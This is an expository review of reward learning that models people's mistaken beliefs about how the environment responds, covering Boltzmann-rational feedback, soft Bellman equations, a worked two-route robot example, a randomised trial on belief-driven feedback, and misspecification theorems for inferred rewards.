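# Incorporating models of human beliefs about environment dynamics into an agent's reward function

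## What a person's feedback reveals about goals and about beliefs

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that uses a person's behaviour or judgements to estimate what they want, so that an artificial agent can pursue it. The data are usually demonstrations, in which the person performs the task, or comparisons, in which the person picks the better of two stretches of the agent's behaviour. The field exists because people find it very hard to write a numerical objective that covers everything they care about.

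People judge an action by what they think it will lead to, and they are sometimes wrong. Someone who steers a robot around a patch of floor may not want it there, or may mistakenly believe it would fall. The robot takes the same detour in both cases. Most reward-learning methods cannot represent the second explanation because they assume the person knows how the world responds to the agent's actions. Shaheen, West and Zhang call this the matched-dynamics assumption in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. Since the late 2010s, a smaller body of work has dropped this assumption and included a model of the person's beliefs in the agent's objective.

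### The decision problem

Nearly all of this work uses a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step under uncertainty. It has a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions the agent can take. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

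The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

The true dynamics, T, are the environment's actual transition probabilities, and the believed dynamics, T_H, are the probabilities the person thinks hold. Any difference between the two is a belief mismatch. The person's reward, r_H, represents what they want, separate from what they believe. Two people with the same r_H but different T_H can act differently and can judge the same behaviour in opposite ways.

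### From choices back to rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high return under a given reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that many different rewards fit the same demonstrations. Some differences between these rewards are harmless, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number, but others change the best policy, perhaps only in states the demonstrator never visited.

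Learning from pairwise preferences requires less of the person. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person picks the better of two short clips of behaviour (trajectory segments). The algorithm then looks for the reward that makes the recorded preferences most probable. This requires a formula for the probability of a preference, usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the first clip is a logistic function of the difference between the two clips' scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this model as the canonical way to train a reward model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it as the binary logit choice model.

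Demonstrations and comparisons turn out to be cases of one rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options, each of which leads to some distribution over trajectories ξ:

P(c) = exp(β · E[r(ξ) | c]) / Σ_c′ exp(β · E[r(ξ) | c′])

The options are the two clips in a comparison, or all the trajectories the person could have produced in a demonstration. A person who follows this rule is called Boltzmann-rational. They are more likely to choose better options, but not certain to choose any particular one. The coefficient β sets how strongly they favor better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. With only two options, the log-odds of choosing one over the other (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal β times the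 difference in their expected reward.

Psychologists and economists used this rule long before roboticists did. An obvious weakness is that someone has to set or estimate β, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating it is especially harmful to the inferred reward. The expectation in the formula matters more here, because a person can only average over the outcomes they think an option leads to. When an option has uncertain consequences, the rule therefore already depends on the person's beliefs.

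### Where the believed dynamics enter

When choices unfold over many steps, three equations carry the Boltzmann rule through time. These are the soft Bellman equations, written here with β = 1 and with the person's own reward and beliefs:

Q(s, a) = r_H(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where s′ follows **T_H**(s′ | s, a)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first equation defines an action's value, Q, as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The second combines the Q-values of the actions available in a state into one number using log-sum-exp, a softened maximum slightly above the largest Q. An ordinary planner would use the largest Q itself, whereas log-sum-exp corresponds to a person who maximises return plus a bonus for randomising. The third equation turns these values into choice probabilities. With a finite horizon, the equations can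 be solved backwards from the last step. With an infinite horizon and γ below 1, repeated substitution converges to a unique solution.

T_H appears only in the expectation in the first equation. (If the reward also depends on the next state, the reward term moves inside the same expectation.) Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, observe that earlier inverse reinforcement learning used the true dynamics there. They replaced these with an unknown internal model and estimated it from the person's actions. Ordinary model-fitting would not have worked, because a record of states, actions and next states is evidence about T. The only evidence about T_H is in the person's actions, to the extent that they make sense given what the person thought would follow.

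The expectation also has to cover outcomes that nobody chooses. An older method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, weights whole trajectories by the exponential of their return, which is safe only when actions have certain results. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a sure path and a shortcut that ends badly half the time. The older formula treats a lucky trip through the shortcut as something a person can choose, subject only to a small fixed penalty, the logarithm of its probability, however bad the unlucky trip would be. A learner that uses this formula misrepresents how people handle risk even if it has their beliefs exactly right.

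### A robot with two routes

A robot has to reach a goal by one of two routes. The long route gives a reward of −4. The short route gives a reward of −1, plus a further −10 if the robot slips. The true chance of slipping is 0.1, but the person believes it is 0.5. There is no discounting, and β is 1.

The short route is actually worth −1 − 0.1 × 10 = −2, which beats the long route's −4, but the person believes it is worth −1 − 0.5 × 10 = −6. The person therefore favours the long route with log-odds of −4 − (−6) = 2, and picks it about 88% of the time. The soft Bellman equations give the same figure, because V at the start is log(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ −3.87 and exp(−4 + 3.87) ≈ 0.88. Someone with the same goals and an accurate belief would take the short route 88% of the time.

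Suppose a learner is given these choices, the two walking costs and the true slip chance. It makes the matched-dynamics assumption, so the only unknown is the penalty. The short route must be worth −6 to produce log-odds of 2, so 1 + 0.1 × penalty = 6, and the learner infers a penalty of 50.

| | Slip chance | Penalty for slipping | Value of short route | Value of long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
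| In truth | 0.1 | 10 | −2 | −4 |
| In the person's mind | 0.5 | 10 | −6 | −4 |
| According to the learner | 0.1 | 50 | −6 | −4 |

The learner reproduces every choice the person makes on this floor, and no number of further choices of the same kind would expose the error.

The wrongly inferred penalty causes harm when the floor changes. If the robot moves to a building where it slips with probability q, the real penalty of 10 makes the short route better whenever 1 + 10q is less than 4, or q is below 0.3. At a penalty of 50, the threshold drops to 0.06. When q is between 0.06 and 0.3, the robot therefore takes the long route even though the short one would be better for the person. A complacent person causes a worse error. If the believed slip chance were 0.02 instead of 0.5, the same learner would infer a penalty of only 2. It would then choose the short route even on a floor where slipping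 was certain, with a predicted cost of 3 and a real cost of 11.

The learner also cannot explain the discrepancy by human error, at least as the Boltzmann rule represents it. Suppose it already knows that the penalty is 10. At the true slip chance, the long route is worse by 2, so the log-odds of choosing it are −2β. Lowering β moves the predicted probability towards 50%, but no positive β makes the worse route the more likely choice, and the person picks it 88% of the time. A false belief can explain these choices because it can change which route the person thinks is best.

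The choices determine only the product of the believed slip chance p and the penalty P. The log-odds of the long route are pP − 3, so log-odds of 2 mean that pP = 5. A chance of 0.5 with a penalty of 10 fits, as do 0.25 with 20, 0.1 with 50 and 0.05 with 100. The matched-dynamics assumption selects one of these pairs, although the choices are equally consistent with the others. Even the figure of 5 depends on knowing β; with β = 2, the same behaviour implies a product of 4. This is a simple example of a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not single out one answer. Separating p from P requires information beyond these choices. Reddy and colleagues, for example, watch people perform tasks whose rewards are already known. If P is known to be 10, the person's choices imply that p = 0.5.

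Comparisons raise the same difficulty, and they also require an assumption about what the person is scoring. Suppose the person sees one clip of the robot taking the long route and another of it crossing by the short route without slipping. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard methods assume people judge only what happened in the clips. Each clip's score is then its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it, which is −4 for the long route and −1 for the short one. This model predicts a preference for the short route with log-odds of 3, whatever the person thinks about slipping. If the person instead prefers the long route with log-odds of 2, a learner that can adjust the walking penalties has to raise the short route's penalty from 1 to 6 to match.

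*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed scoring clips instead by regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available. In a grid-world task, regret predicted people's actual preferences better than partial return did. Regret treats the dry crossing as a risky choice that happened to turn out well. The person believes the short route is worse than the long one by 2, so the model gives the observed log-odds. But regret depends on the values of actions, which depend on the dynamics, so a learner that computes regret with T again infers a penalty of 50. Regret is the more realistic model of how people judge, but it lets their false beliefs affect the inferred reward, which partial return does not.

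The learner can also infer a goal that the person does not have at all. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving by the left edge would reappear on the right, near the treasure. The person therefore prefers to see the robot go left. A learner that scores by regret, and knows that the grid does not wrap, infers a large reward on the left, where there is nothing the person wants. In an example from *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020), a robot vacuum cleaner cannot grip hardwood, so it cleans everywhere except the living room. An owner who does not know about this limitation gives it a low rating, and the learner treats the rating as evidence of what the owner values. Experiments have since shown that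 changing people's beliefs about the dynamics changes their feedback.

### Two purposes of a belief model

Suppose a designer does learn that the person believes 0.5 and that the penalty is 10. There are two defensible answers to what the robot should do, and they lead to different routes.

One purpose of modelling beliefs is to recover r_H by removing the effect of the person's false belief, so that the agent can pursue r_H under T. The robot then takes the short route, because −2 is better than −4 by the person's own standards, and the person would presumably agree if they knew the true odds. Reddy and colleagues apply this idea to a video game in which players land a spacecraft with unintuitive controls. Their system estimates what the player thinks the controls do, uses that to infer which state the player is trying to reach, and then takes the action that leads there under the real physics.

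The other purpose is to make the agent act as the person expects. The target is then the expected policy, π_H, the behaviour the person anticipates given r_H and T_H, and here it mostly takes the long route. Closeness to this policy is usually called explicability, which *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines as how close a plan comes to the observer's expectations. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) adds a weighted explicability term to an engineered reward, r_A, which the designer gives the agent. Its motivating case is a drone in a strong wind that the observer does not know about. The observer expects a nearly straight flight. A wide curve would be the efficient path, but a zigzag is closer to what the observer expects, and the weight on explicability sets how much efficiency the drone gives up to match that expectation.

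The appropriate purpose depends on the person's position. If the person wants the parcel delivered and never sees the robot, following a false belief loses 2 on every trip and gains nothing. But a person who works beside the robot has to anticipate its movements, and Gong and Zhang argue that unexpected behaviour reduces trust and team performance. The first purpose also depends heavily on the agent's own dynamics model. If the designer has the slip chance wrong and the person has it right, correcting the person's supposed mistake sends the robot onto the ice. The second purpose is limited because the person's expectations may be impossible to meet. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) constructs a task in which the person believes that pressing a certain button leads to the goal, and shows that no reward function would yield a policy that meets the person's expectations in the robot's actual environment.

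The ambiguity between slip chance and penalty matters more for pursuing the person's goal than for predicting the route they expect. Predicting that route on this floor requires only the product, 5, whether it comes from a slip chance of 0.5 and a penalty of 10 or from 0.1 and 50. Gong and Zhang go further and combine the person's beliefs and expected policy into a single learned function, a surrogate reward. To pursue the person's goal under the true dynamics, the robot needs to know the penalty by itself, because it has to multiply the penalty by the true slip chance of 0.1, which the person never had in mind.

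## What goes wrong when mistaken beliefs are ignored

The matched-dynamics assumption causes trouble only if people's feedback depends on what they believe about the dynamics. Researchers had mostly taken this dependence for granted in multi-step tasks. In 2026, Shaheen and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial in which 211 people judged and changed a cartoon elf's plans.

### The trial

Elfie the elf has to cross a 6-by-12 grid to fetch a cookie without falling into a hole. The researchers generated 20 maps and solved each one twice, with the same rewards (−1 for a step, 10 for the cookie, −100 for a hole) but different dynamics. On stable ground every move succeeds, so walking beside a hole adds no risk. On slippery ground, a tile beside a hole has a one-in-three chance of sending Elfie towards it, which adds an expected loss of about 33 per tile, enough to justify a long detour. A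 learner that assumes the ground is stable can't attribute this detour to the risk of falling, so it can explain it only as a dislike of the tiles beside holes.

The researchers used a two-stage design to change what people believed while keeping the goal the same. Participants first saw a grassy landscape and an icy one, and the researchers randomly assigned each person one of the two for the games. Participants then gave baseline answers. They rated on a five-point scale how likely Elfie was to slip on a plan that followed the cliff edges and on one that avoided them, and they drew their own paths. Next, each participant read one of two randomly assigned texts. The safe text described stable tiles and completely safe edges, and the danger text described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Participants then rated the plan that followed the edges again, and this second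 rating is the trial's measure of T_H.

People gave feedback through three games, played in random order, with five scored maps in each. In the comparison game, they chose between two paths, one based on the stable solution and one on the slippery solution. In the correction game, they dragged points on a proposed path. In the off-switch game, they placed up to five obstacles, which forced Elfie to plan again from the point of interruption. The researchers scored all three games on one scale using dynamic time warping, which measures how far apart two paths are even if they differ in length. A high score means the person's paths resembled those that suit slippery ground.

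The analysis splits the text's effect on the feedback into two parts. The indirect effect runs through the person's beliefs. It is the text's effect on the slip rating (a) multiplied by the association between the rating and the feedback among people who read the same text (b). The direct effect (c′) is the effect that remains after accounting for the rating. The researchers estimated both effects separately for each landscape, controlling for the baselines. The figures below compare the safe text with the danger text, in standard deviations.

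| | Grassy landscape | Icy landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Text → slip rating (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Slip rating → feedback (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (a × b) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect (c′) | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The safe text lowered perceived risk, and people who perceived less risk gave feedback closer to the stable-ground paths. The interval for this indirect effect excludes zero in both landscapes. Averaged over the two, the effect was −0.460 (interval −0.649 to −0.283). The direct and indirect effects add up to a shift of about one standard deviation in each landscape. The indirect effect, which runs through the slip rating, makes up a little over half of the total on grass and about a third on ice.

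### How much the trial establishes

The total shift is the most secure finding because the texts were randomly assigned. The split between direct and indirect effects is less secure because the slip ratings were not. A cautious person might rate the edge as risky and also prefer wide detours for other reasons, which would inflate b. The baselines reduce this problem but may not eliminate it. There is also a likely error in the other direction, because a single five-point rating measures belief crudely, and any part of the belief it misses is counted in the direct effect.

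Some of the direct effect may also come from participants obeying the texts. The researchers worded the texts as descriptions of the ground so that participants would not just do what they thought the experimenters wanted. But the danger text opened with "BE CAREFUL!" and the safe text with "Relax", and a participant could follow either instruction without forming any belief about the tiles.

Shaheen and colleagues also conclude that the effect is consistent across the three games and the two landscapes. They base this on finding no statistically significant differences, which is weaker than showing that the effects are equal. The interval for the difference between the landscapes runs from −0.641 to 0.102, so the difference could be larger than the average indirect effect. Still, nothing in the results suggests that a designer could avoid the problem by switching from comparisons to corrections.

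About 97% of the participants were students, nearly all at Arizona State University, with an average age of 20. This probably casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence. The texts were also blunt, and misconceptions about a real robot may be subtler. Participants never saw Elfie move, which kept their beliefs from changing during the games but removed an obvious way to discover their mistakes. Shaheen and colleagues reply that a cautious user might never let an agent attempt the action that would correct the belief, but their trial cannot show how often that happens.

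The researchers also did not fit a reward to the feedback, so they showed that T_H affects what people tell an agent but not how large the resulting error in the reward is. Dandekar and colleagues had already shown, in a driving task, that people's beliefs about the agent's abilities affect their feedback too. Most of what researchers know about the size of the reward error comes from theory.

### No tolerance in the worst case

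*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies a learner with unlimited data, so no error can come from a small sample. In the paper, a behavioural model is a rule that turns a reward into a policy. The learner assumes one rule while the person follows another, and the learner picks a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed rule. The assumed rule is robust if every reward the learner could pick has the same optimal policies as the person's reward. A stricter test requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

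The Boltzmann model does fairly well when the learner is wrong about how people choose. It leads to the right optimal policies for any demonstrator who might take any action but is most likely to take the best ones. It also leads to the right ranking of policies if the learner has the wrong β. The soft Bellman model, which Skalse and Abate analyse as causal entropy maximisation, still leads to the right ranking if the learner is wrong about the level of randomness, but not under any other error. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

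If the learner's transition function differs at all from the person's, even the weaker guarantee fails for every one of these models. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and an otherwise unrestricted reward that can depend on the next state. It also assumes that behaviour stays the same when a change in the reward leaves every action's expected reward unchanged, which is true of nearly every sensible model of behaviour.

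In the two-route floor example, the person believes that the robot slips half the time. Suppose their reward also included 100 for slipping and −100 for crossing dry. These amounts cancel under their beliefs, so they still value the short route at −6 and make the same choices. At the true slip chance of 0.1, the amounts do not cancel, and the real value of the short route falls from −2 to −82. With the signs reversed, it rises to 78. The person's behaviour therefore fits both rewards, although the best route under T is different for each.

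The learner could know that the person believes 0.5 and still be unable to tell these rewards apart. A more general lemma in the same paper shows that behaviour planned under one set of dynamics cannot guarantee recovery of a reward with the right optimal policies under another. So even a perfect model of T_H is not enough to recover a reward that is safe to optimise under T. In the earlier example, knowing the belief was enough to recover the penalty of 10 only because the learner already knew the walking costs and that a dry crossing had no value of its own.

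Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such restrictions can make the inference work, but the common ones may be too weak. Even a reward that depends only on the current state and action can include a bonus that the person gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it, a change known as potential shaping. The reward includes the expected value of this bonus under T_H, which is the wrong value under T.

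Even a small difference between T_H and T can make the inferred reward very different from the person's reward. Skalse and Abate had left this question open two years earlier, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) answers it by measuring the distance between rewards. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. For unrestricted rewards, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible, however small the difference between the two transition functions. A reward that ranks all policies equally is also at a distance of 0.5, so the guarantee is no better than learning nothing. The inferred reward is equally sensitive to errors in the discount factor.

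This is a worst-case result, and a single bad pair of rewards is enough to prove it. On the two-route floor, the bad pairs become less plausible as the mismatch shrinks. If the person believed that the slip chance was 0.11, the hidden terms would have to be about 890 for slipping and −110 for crossing dry just to lower the real value of the short route by 10. Most designers would willingly rule out a person who values slipping that highly. Skalse and Abate allow for this by restricting the analysis to a set of likely rewards, but the designer then has to be right that the set contains the person's reward.

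More recent theory still does not cover mistaken beliefs about dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends its guarantees to a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective, or more or less random than the learner assumes, but this demonstrator plans with the real dynamics in every environment.

### Error that shrinks with the mismatch

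Other results are more encouraging, partly because they measure something else. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, looked at the return of the learned policy. Their expert demonstrates a task under one set of dynamics. The learner has to act under another, and searches for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. Compared with what it would have learned from demonstrations under its own dynamics, its return changes by at most

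γ / (1 − γ)² × R_max × d

Here R_max is the largest absolute reward. The mismatch d is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities, for the state and action where that sum is largest. The result requires finitely many states and actions, a reward that depends only on the state, and dynamics under which the learner can reproduce the expert's visits.

The bound is loose. At γ = 0.9 it equals 90 × R_max × d, but the returns of two policies cannot differ by more than 20 × R_max, so the bound is uninformative once d exceeds about 0.22. That value of d corresponds to a difference of 0.11 in the probability of slipping. In a three-state example that Viano and colleagues construct, with rewards between −1 and 1, the actual loss at this γ is 9 × d, which is still proportional to the mismatch but a tenth of the bound.

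This result is compatible with the negative theorems, because a policy can visit the right states even if the reward behind it ranks other policies badly. The setting also differs from that of a false belief, because Viano's expert acts under different dynamics, whereas a mistaken person plans with T_H and acts under T. If a learner under T copies that person's state visits, d is zero and the bound implies no loss relative to ordinary imitation, but the learner reproduces the person's mistake. The result applies more naturally to someone who sketches a plan that nobody carries out, as in the elf trial, because the plan unfolds only under T_H.

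Viano and colleagues also propose a remedy that does not require knowing the expert's dynamics. They train the learner against an opponent that occasionally takes over and makes the worst available move. In their grid-worlds, this learner's performance held up as the mismatch grew, while the standard method's declined. The designer still needs a rough idea of how large the mismatch is, because an opponent that is too weak gives little protection and one that is too strong makes the learner overcautious.

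In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) bound the error in the inferred reward parameters, θ. They quantify the gap between the person's actual policy, π*, and the policy the learner assumes, π̃, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another.

With continuous actions, reward inference can fail badly even when the assumed model of the demonstrator is almost correct. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but whose data lead to an enormous error in θ. This can happen even when every recorded action is the demonstrator's most likely one. The proof changes the demonstrator's policy at exactly the actions in the dataset, and real people are unlikely to deviate from the model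 in this way.

The positive result excludes such cases:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The inequality bounds the average squared error in the inferred parameters in terms of the average divergence over the states the person visits. When the divergence comes from false beliefs about the dynamics, it is at most 2|A|R_max / (1 − γ)² times the mismatch, where |A| is the number of actions. Because the error is squared, the bound on the error itself shrinks only with the square root of the mismatch, so halving it requires a model of the person's beliefs that is four times as accurate.

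Two conditions matter most. The data must single out one reward, which rules out the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's theorems. The policies must also be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with c measuring how strongly. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition. The two-route choice avoids the problem, since a higher penalty for slipping always makes the long route more likely. If the penalty is the only unknown and a person believes the chance of slipping is 0.11 instead of 0.1, the learner infers a penalty of 11 instead of 10.

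The experiments fit the positive result. In three grid-worlds, a simulated demonstrator underestimated how often moves go astray, and the error in the inferred reward rose smoothly with the error in the demonstrator's belief. Hong and colleagues then collected play from 10 people in a spacecraft-landing game and trained one policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred landing site fell as the researchers shifted the learner's assumed policy from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy. This is an easy test because every intermediate model already includes the correct one, the imitation policy, whereas a real attempt to model these players could introduce other errors.

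Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because a very small reward and its negative are close together as lists of numbers but rank policies in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that the data determine a single reward. Both criticisms are fair, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge the same limitations. Their result is probably the better guide for a designer who has good reason to believe that only a few quantities are unknown, but the negative theorems are harder to dismiss when the reward model is a large neural network that can represent almost any reward.

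More feedback does not remove an error of this kind. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a learner that cannot see the state directly and has to infer it with an imperfect model. Their bound on the reward error includes a sampling term that vanishes as people supply more comparisons, a model-error term that remains, and a term from regularisation, which stabilises the estimate. The proof assumes enough randomness for the learner's past errors about the state to fade, so it does not cover nearly deterministic environments. The imperfect model here belongs to the learner, so the result is analogous to the problem of false human beliefs but does not solve it.

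*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) instead caps the total deviation of feedback from the true reward, and derives upper and lower bounds on the resulting loss. A lasting false belief fits this approach poorly because it distorts every comparison involving the misunderstood action, so the total deviation keeps growing.

Another approach is to adjust β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies it with the content of each response, so the learner need not discount every answer to a question that invites bias. This may limit the influence of a mistaken judgement, but it cannot account for a reversed preference like the one on the two-route floor. A related problem is that people who are still learning the dynamics do not have perfect estimates of the value of each action. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning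 Agent* (2026) obtains general guarantees when such a person is Boltzmann-rational, but points out that perfect Boltzmann behaviour requires perfect estimates.

### When a known mistake helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person can often teach a learner more about their reward than a rational person can, provided that the learner models the person's mistakes correctly. They simulated people with various biases by altering the equations of a rational planner, and measured how much probability an exact Bayesian learner gave to the true reward.

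Two of the biases are belief mismatches. An optimist's T_H exaggerates the chance of outcomes the person would like, while the other bias makes the world seem more or less predictable than it is. In 20 small random environments, with 30 steps of behaviour to learn from, optimism of a certain strength gave the best inference, followed by an exaggerated belief in randomness. For every type of bias except a distorted sensitivity to gains and losses, some setting gave better inference than full rationality.

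Rational behaviour can reveal little about a person's reward because the same action is best under many different rewards. In one grid-world, a rational person steers away from a hole whichever of two prizes is larger. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger prize, which reveals the preference. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments, rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while behaviour that follows a particular irrational rule reveals it completely.

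This effect is milder on the two-route floor. Each extra unit of penalty raises the log-odds of the long route by 0.5 for the person who believes the chance of incurring the penalty is 0.5, but by only 0.1 for the person whose belief is accurate. At a penalty of 10, both people pick their preferred route 88% of the time, so their choices are equally noisy. A learner that knows what each person believes can therefore estimate the penalty as precisely from one choice by the mistaken person as from 25 by the accurate one.

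The advantage disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as merely noisy, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. An approximate model was often enough to prevent this. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

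All of these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues used simulation because real people have several biases at once and an experimenter has no independent record of what a real person wants. Their results show what a learner could gain from a good model of someone's mistakes, but not how to obtain one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids specifying the type of mistake in advance, but to handle systematic errors it needs training demonstrations from people who err in the same way.

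## Learning the person's beliefs first and the reward second

A learner can separate what a person believes from what they want by watching them act on a task whose reward it already knows, because their beliefs are then the only unknown behind their choices. Two-stage learning first estimates T_H from such tasks, then keeps that estimate fixed while it infers the reward on a new task.

On the two-route floor, one extra task is enough to separate the person's belief from the penalty. The robot now carries something cheap, and the learner knows that the penalty for a slip is only 4. The penalties for walking are unchanged. A person who believes the slip chance is p values the short route at −1 − 4p and the long route at −4, so the log-odds of choosing the long route are 4p − 3. The person chooses it 27% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of −1, so p is 0.5. From the original task,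 the learner could infer only that the believed slip chance times the penalty was 5. Dividing 5 by 0.5 gives the correct penalty of 10.

This calculation assumes that β is 1. If β were 2, the same person would produce log-odds of −2 on the low-penalty task and 4 on the original one, and the learner would infer a slip chance of 0.25 and a penalty of 28. A second task with a known penalty removes the need for this assumption. With known penalties of 4 and 8, the log-odds are β(4p − 3) and β(8p − 3), which together determine β and p.

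An early version of the idea came from neuroscience. In *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, Golub, Chase and Yu (2013) studied a primate that controlled a brain-machine interface, which turns recorded brain activity into movement. They knew the goal of each movement, so they could estimate how the animal thought the device responded. The estimated beliefs explained the recorded activity significantly better than the true dynamics did. In a follow-up with two monkeys, *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) attributed about 65% of the errors in steering a cursor to mistaken beliefs about the device, and checked this on trials left out of the fit.

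Economists also infer preferences and beliefs from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that they use the same soft Bellman equations as inverse reinforcement learning. But economists attribute the randomness in a person's choices to tastes that the person knows and the observer cannot see.

### Fitting the believed dynamics

The 2013 method required linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. Reddy and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2018 with an algorithm they call inverse soft Q-learning. It takes demonstrations from several tasks, each with a known reward r_i. Every task has its own Q-function, Q_i, because the same action is worth different amounts under different goals, but all the tasks share one T_H. The algorithm looks for the Q-functions and the T_H that solve this problem:

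minimise Σ_i Σ_(s,a)∈D_i −log π_i(a | s)

subject to δ_i(s, a) = 0 for every task i, state s and action a

D_i is the set of state–action pairs recorded on task i, and π_i is the Boltzmann policy that follows from Q_i. Minimising the first line makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. The term δ_i is the soft Bellman error:

δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − E[r_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′)], where s′ follows **T_H**(s′ | s, a)

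The constraint requires each action's Q-value to equal its known reward plus the value of what the person thinks will follow. Without it, we could not infer beliefs from the fit, because a flexible Q-function can reproduce almost any set of choices. On the floor with the cheap load, Q must be −4 for the long route and −1 − 4p for the short one. The algorithm can then adjust only p, and the recorded choices are most probable at p = 0.5.

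Enforcing the constraint exactly is difficult, so Reddy and colleagues add its violations to the objective as a cost:

Σ_i Σ_(s,a)∈D_i −log π_i(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ_i Σ_s,a δ_i(s, a)²

Gradient descent then adjusts the Q-functions and T_H together. The constant ρ sets how heavily violations of the constraint are penalized. If it is too low, the Q-functions can fit the choices independently of T_H, and the estimate of T_H means little. Reddy and colleagues used 0.002 in two experiments and 2 in another, so a designer will probably need to tune it. One reviewer of their paper considered the method sound but called this way of handling the constraint inefficient and unstable.

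The algorithm needs two more approximations when states are continuous. It cannot check the constraint at infinitely many states, so it checks a sample of states that a random policy visits. To avoid averaging over every possible next state, it can also assume that the person expects exactly one outcome from each action. This assumption can represent a misunderstanding about steering, but not a belief that there is a 0.5 chance of slipping.

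Several versions of T_H can still fit the same demonstrations. With only one task, the fit may settle on a T_H in which the person's actions lead straight to that task's target. Demonstrations with many different targets make this explanation much harder to sustain. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T_H to outcomes that some real action could produce:

T_H(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a)

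Here f(b | s, a) is the probability that a person who takes action a in state s intends the effect that action b really has. This description exactly fits someone who has confused two buttons, but it doesn't fit someone who thinks a wall is passable, because no real action goes through the wall.

### Inferring a reward or carrying out an intention

To infer a new reward, the learner puts the fitted T_H into the soft Bellman equations and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. It uses T again only when it plans the agent's own behaviour.

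The fitted beliefs can also help a person while they act, without any reward inference. In the spacecraft game, the system replaces the player's action, a_h, with the real action whose outcome comes closest to what the player expects:

a = argmin_b KL(T_H(· | s, a_h) ‖ T(· | s, b))

This rule treats the next state the person expects as the one they want, so it corrects how they carry out a plan but not the plan itself. On the two-route floor, a person who chooses the long route expects to arrive dry. The system takes the long route because it is the surest way to arrive dry, even though the short route would serve the person better. Inferring the reward and planning again under T would correct that mistake.

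The rule can even reproduce an outcome that the person fears. Suppose they choose the short route and expect to slip half the time. If the robot would actually slip half the time on a third route, the system would prefer that route to the short one, where the robot's chance of slipping is only 0.1. This cannot happen when the person expects a single definite outcome.

### Simulated users and a spacecraft game

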